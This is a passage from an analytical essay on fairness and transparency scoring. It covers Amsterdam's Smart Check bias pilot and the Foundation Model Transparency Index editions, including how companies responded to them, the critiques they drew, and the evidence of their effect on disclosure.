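Before the city stopped the pilot, its executive agreed that bias is at least as hard to detect in people as in an algorithm. It did so in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the local audit office, where it also agreed to discuss with the council how certain the city must be that a system is free of bias. If officials must be certain, no model will pass, because a finite test can't exclude every small difference. Caseworkers would not pass either, though they aren't required to before they start work.

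A later letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, shows how little the city could measure about its staff. Between 2021 and 2023 the city received 301 complaints about how staff treated people, but it had not sorted them by type. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their description. The city planned to add a budget indicator for the share of people who feel correctly treated, but conceded that this figure gives no insight into experiences of racism or discrimination.

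The letter also announces a more promising measure, which is to add random checks to the existing checks on suspicious applications to see whether bias plays a part. If staff investigate only people they already suspect, they find errors only among those people, and their records then seem to confirm the suspicion. Random checks give an estimate of how common errors are in each group that doesn't depend on suspicion. They would also have given Smart Check better training data. However, they subject some people to an investigation without any grounds for suspecting them.

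Even a good estimate would not settle whether the process is lawful. TU Eindhoven's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch report on methods for measuring discrimination, finds that lawyers and data scientists often remain unsure where such methods overlap with the legal test and where they differ.

### Why a bad score mattered in one city

The Amsterdam score affected a decision because a politician had to defend the pilot. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The system was also publicly known, and the city gave journalists enough material to check the figures. In New York, no one has to act on a low ratio, and outsiders often can't tell whether there is a system to score.

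New York shows that a legal duty to publish fairness scores does not ensure that many employers will publish them, and Amsterdam shows that a model can pass a fairness test and then fail the same test a year later. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the failure in Amsterdam because the city was unusually careful, although a larger pilot or a better cutoff might have changed the result.

The cases can't show how common such failures are. Journalists and researchers had reasons to study both, since New York's law was the first of its kind and Amsterdam was exceptionally open. A fairness audit that led a company to fix its software would attract much less attention. The two cities also differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that a pass mark would have improved New York's law. A pass mark would have attached consequences to a bad score, but it would also have given employers with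 bad scores a stronger reason to decide that the law didn't cover their software.

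## Transparency scores in public use: the index of AI developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives transparency scores to companies that build leading AI models. (A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many uses.) A group of university researchers published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. A New York employer can avoid publishing an impact ratio by deciding that the city's hiring law doesn't cover it, but AI companies have less control over their transparency scores because the researchers sometimes score them without their cooperation. No law requires companies to take part and a low score carries no fine, so the index shows how they respond when little more than reputation and sales is at stake.

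### One point per answer

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the first edition, 32 indicators covered the resources used to build a model, such as training data, the people who label it and computing power; 33 covered the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and 35 covered its distribution and use. Each yes earns one point, so all indicators have equal weight, and the score is the total.

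For one indicator, a company gets the point if it names the owner of the hardware on which it trained its model. It gets nothing if it leaves the owner out, even if it considers the answer obvious. Another indicator covers the model's capabilities. Under the original rule, a company needed only "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) decided that a description as broad as "text generation" was not useful. Their edition requires a company to list the abilities it specifically aimed for in post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. Seven of 13 companies did so.

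Two researchers score every answer separately and then settle any differences. They agreed on about 85% of answers in the first two editions and 89% in the third, so the scoring is fairly reliable. They then send the results to the company, which can contest them. In 2023 eight of the ten companies did, and gained an average of 1.25 points. In 2025 this stage raised scores by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The information available to the researchers depends heavily on how much work each company puts into providing it.

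The index counts disclosures as a proxy for transparency, but some disclosures are hard to check or interpret. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their model's abilities, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. Meta reported that training its Llama 4 model caused 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions by one accounting method and none by another, which credits the company for clean electricity. A company can also earn a point by admitting a failure. OpenAI's score rose from 48 to 49 in 2024, and the only change in its answers was that it explained it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting AI-written text.

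As with the plain averages in the country index, one disclosure can make up for the lack of another. In 2025 Google scored 41 and Amazon 39, but they differed on 18 indicators. Google met ten of these and Amazon met the other eight.

### Why the three averages are hard to compare

The average score rose from 37 to 58 and then fell to 41. The researchers changed the method each time:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
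|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the evidence | Researchers | Companies | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average of the six companies in every edition | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the second, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), they asked companies to write their own reports, which could include previously unpublished facts. This new information added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44, only 7 points above the first edition's.

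Some of those 7 points may reflect information that was already public in 2023 but that the researchers missed. In 2025, when they again had to search on behalf of six companies, they also had an AI agent search. The agent found additional relevant information on an average of 13 indicators per company, though it missed information the researchers had found on eight. The researchers' 2023 search probably had similar gaps, which would make the 2023 average too low.

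The later fall of 17 points is also misleading. The average score of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only 6 points, from 55.3 to 49.2. But that average includes large gains by IBM (from 64 to 95) and Writer, a start-up that sells AI to businesses (from 56 to 72). The other seven lost an average of 14.6 points. Some of that loss must come from new and stricter questions, but the nine unchanged indicators are too few to show how much.

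The index team announced the results in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, which acknowledges that the criteria changed. Transparency has probably declined at most of these companies, though the averages alone can't establish this. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that the average is still 4 points above its 2023 level, but that comparison has the same weaknesses.

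### Answers that companies stopped giving

Better evidence of a decline comes from comparing a company's answers to the same question in different years. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

| Company | Question | Answer in 2024 | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Who provided the computing power? | Microsoft Azure | None |
| AI21 Labs | How much training data did you use? | 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments) | None |
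| Meta | What hardware did you use, and how much? | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |
| Mistral | Are the model's weights public? | Yes | No |

(Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)

These answers do not depend on how the researchers add up points, but they concern different models, because each company had a new flagship by 2025. OpenAI, for example, had named the supplier for GPT-4 but did not name one for o3. The companies declined to give the same facts about newer products, rather than retracting what they had said about older ones. This is still a loss for the public, since customers are more likely to use the newer products.

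Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret because the two scores are for different kinds of model. In 2024 the company chose an open model, Mistral 7B, for assessment. In 2025 it did not submit a report, and the researchers scored a closed model, Medium 3. A company that offers both kinds can get very different scores depending on which one the researchers assess, so the fall exaggerates any change in Mistral's general policy.

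Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is due more to its own decisions. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and did not describe which behaviours it permitted or restricted, though it had described them for Llama 2. OpenAI's documents also became less informative about how the company enforces its rules. Its GPT-4 document described human reviewers, automated filters, warnings and bans, while the o3 document covers little beyond the model's ability to refuse some requests for images.

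Companies that withhold information usually cite competition or security. Google told the researchers that exact computing figures, combined with other details, could help rivals or criminals work out its methods. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to disclose little about training data. IBM earned all 34 points for resources in 2025, so full disclosure is possible. But IBM estimated that its model cost only $10 million to build, and it probably had less to lose from disclosure than a company spending far more to stay ahead.

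### How companies responded to the score

Developers responded most clearly to the index's second edition. The researchers contacted 19 developers, and 14 submitted reports with new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The company Writer, for example, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024), companies met 51% of the indicators on computing power, up from 17%. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 75 with the same model and the same questions, so the increase didn't come from a new product or an easier test.

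The share of points for data labour, meaning the people who write or label training data, rose from 17% to 50%, but much of that increase came from three developers that reported using no outside workers. Among the other developers, the share was 36%.

A direct request may have mattered more than the earlier publicity. In 2024 the eight previously scored developers scored only about one point higher than the six newcomers. If embarrassment over the first edition had been the main cause of improvement, the gap should have been wider. But every developer had seen the 100 questions, which probably prompted the newcomers to disclose more as well. Some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked about transparency.

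Participation then fell from 74% to 30% in 2025, when only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report. Of the other 16, one said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. The researchers scored six of these companies anyway, but not the remaining ten, which included Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, while the six that did not averaged 25. This may be because secretive companies are less likely to volunteer a report. To check, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can meet only by publishing something the researchers could find, such as a log of changes to the model. Companies with their own reports met an average of 4.6 of these, and the others met 3.5. The first group averaged about a third higher on these indicators, but more than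 twice as high overall. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that writing a report raises a company's score considerably, even among companies with similar disclosure habits.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored near the middle in 2025, between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five shrank from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, which fits this explanation. However, similar legal advice and similar competitors could produce the same pattern, and five companies are too few to tell these explanations apart. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the five coordinated their answers. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other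 businesses, which have more reason than ordinary users to ask where a model's data came from.

### Does the index measure paperwork?

In October 2023, soon after the index's first edition, Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that develops AI models openly. They had a stake because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open research model, or belonged to institutions involved in it. The index gave BLOOM-Z 53 points, and they thought it deserved 85.

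Lambert and colleagues' broadest objection was that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They counted more than ten indicators that did not apply to a research model anyone can download. For example, the developers of such a model could not report how many people it affected without monitoring users and betraying their trust. The index's researchers replied that developers could earn points on user data by stating that they did not store or sell any. A team that knows about the question in advance can do this, but Lambert and colleagues thought it unreasonable to penalise researchers for not denying practices nobody had accused them of.

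The 2024 results partly contradicted the critics. StarCoder, an open model from a research collaboration backed by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, came first with 85 points on the same 100 indicators. An open project could therefore score very well once its developers had written their answers to fit the questions. However, the 2025 edition adds indicators on organisation charts and whistleblower protection, and Wan and colleagues describe the index as a way to measure AI companies, which comes close to conceding that it was never designed for research projects.

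The critics also complained that releasing the weights and training data, which lets outsiders check a developer's claims, was worth only 3 points out of 100. The researchers answered that open weights helped a developer on six indicators. The critics then found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had scored on five of the six, which weakened the reply. In 2025, open weights and outside access to the data were worth one point each. Releasing training code, describing the data well enough to recreate it, and making three kinds of test repeatable could add five more. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released their weights and scored 32, 31 and 26, well below Anthropic, which kept its weights closed and scored 46.

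Whether that ranking is wrong depends on how transparency is defined. Lambert (2023) defines it as "openness in good faith". Wan and colleagues distinguish openness, which means giving the public a model's weights, from transparency, which means giving it information. The distinction is sensible, because a person can download a model and still not know whose writing it was trained on or how much electricity the training used. But without the weights or the data, outsiders cannot verify much of the information that earns points.

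The critics also predicted a "mostly pay-to-win game", in which companies would hire staff to write something about every item on the list, and the largest companies would benefit most. The first part has some support, since the researchers gave companies sample answers in 2025 and almost every answer from IBM, the top scorer, followed their format. The second part looks wrong so far, because two start-ups came next and Google, Amazon and Meta were far behind. IBM's answers also contained substantive information, including that data processing accounted for $4 million of its model's $10 million cost. Only one other company disclosed this kind of figure.

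The researchers dealt with some of the narrower complaints but not others:

| Complaint in 2023 | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Developers that rent computers may not know how much energy they use | A company can earn the point by explaining this and naming the supplier that has the figure |
| Developers lose a point for silence about government inquiries, even if they have had none | The indicator has gone |
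| There are no agreed tests of "trustworthiness" | The indicators on risk now cover it |
| There is no reliable way to detect AI-written text | The indicator remains |
| Some pairs of questions are really two levels of one question | Pairs remain, such as whether a company tests for risks and whether others can repeat the tests |

Lambert was one of the outside reviewers of the new indicators, but he did not necessarily endorse the result. The critics had also found information in the BLOOM-Z paper that the index marked as missing, such as who owned the model's computers. That complaint seems well founded, given how much the AI agent later found.

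### A progress report without a ranking

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) takes a different approach. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners. Its report covers 13 organisations and, as AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) notes, concerns what happens after a model's release. Instead of giving each company a total, it grades progress on four practices since 2025, separately for the leaders on each practice and for the rest of the field:

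| Practice | Leaders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about usage | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and breaches of policy | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The first row has two grades because the organisation's web page gives "Limited" in one place and "Moderate" in another. Word grades need a clear rule as much as numerical scores do, and mistakes in them are harder to spot because nobody can check them by adding them up.

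This approach separates practices that a single total score would combine. The public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still does not know how common serious harms are. Companies report child sexual abuse material, but the extent of most other misuse remains unknown. Partnership on AI also found that companies report environmental effects in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare even when all of them disclose something.

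Without a ranking, companies have less reason to chase easy points, but also less reason to worry about a bad result, because a company outside the leading group can go unnoticed among "everyone else". Since the grades describe progress, they do not show how much a group was already publishing in 2025.

### Who has used the information?

Disclosure helps the public only if somebody can act on it, for example if a customer chooses another supplier or a regulator investigates. Most of the evidence concerns influence on policy. Wan and colleagues report that lawmakers drew on the 2023 index for the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress. This is the researchers' account of their own influence, though one of them, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the EU's code of practice for AI models, which gave their ideas a direct route into policy. For the other project,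 Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) mentions that a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology cited the partnership's 2025 progress report, but a citation doesn't show that anyone changed a decision because of the work.

According to Stanford HAI's article, British lawmakers questioned Google after it was slow to publish documentation for Gemini 2.5. They were holding the company to a public promise, not to its transparency score.

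The index has probably changed what companies publish about security. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models' weights had published nothing about how they did so. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index described their protections, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of these disclosures to the index. The index does not measure whether the weights are any safer.

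Audits of face recognition provide stronger evidence that publicity can change a product. Bommasani and colleagues recount that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found large gaps in accuracy between demographic groups in systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the systems again a year later, those three companies had reduced the gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as the original ones. Amazon and Kairos served as a comparison group, and the auditors measured how the products worked instead of what the companies wrote about them.

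Nobody has reported a similar test for the transparency index. Such a test would have to track something outside the score, such as data workers' wages or the electricity used in training, and compare companies that disclosed it with companies that did not. A test of legal pressure may come sooner. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026, and Wan and colleagues matched their questions on data to the EU's template. The next edition could show whether a legal duty makes companies answer questions that most have ignored in all three editions.
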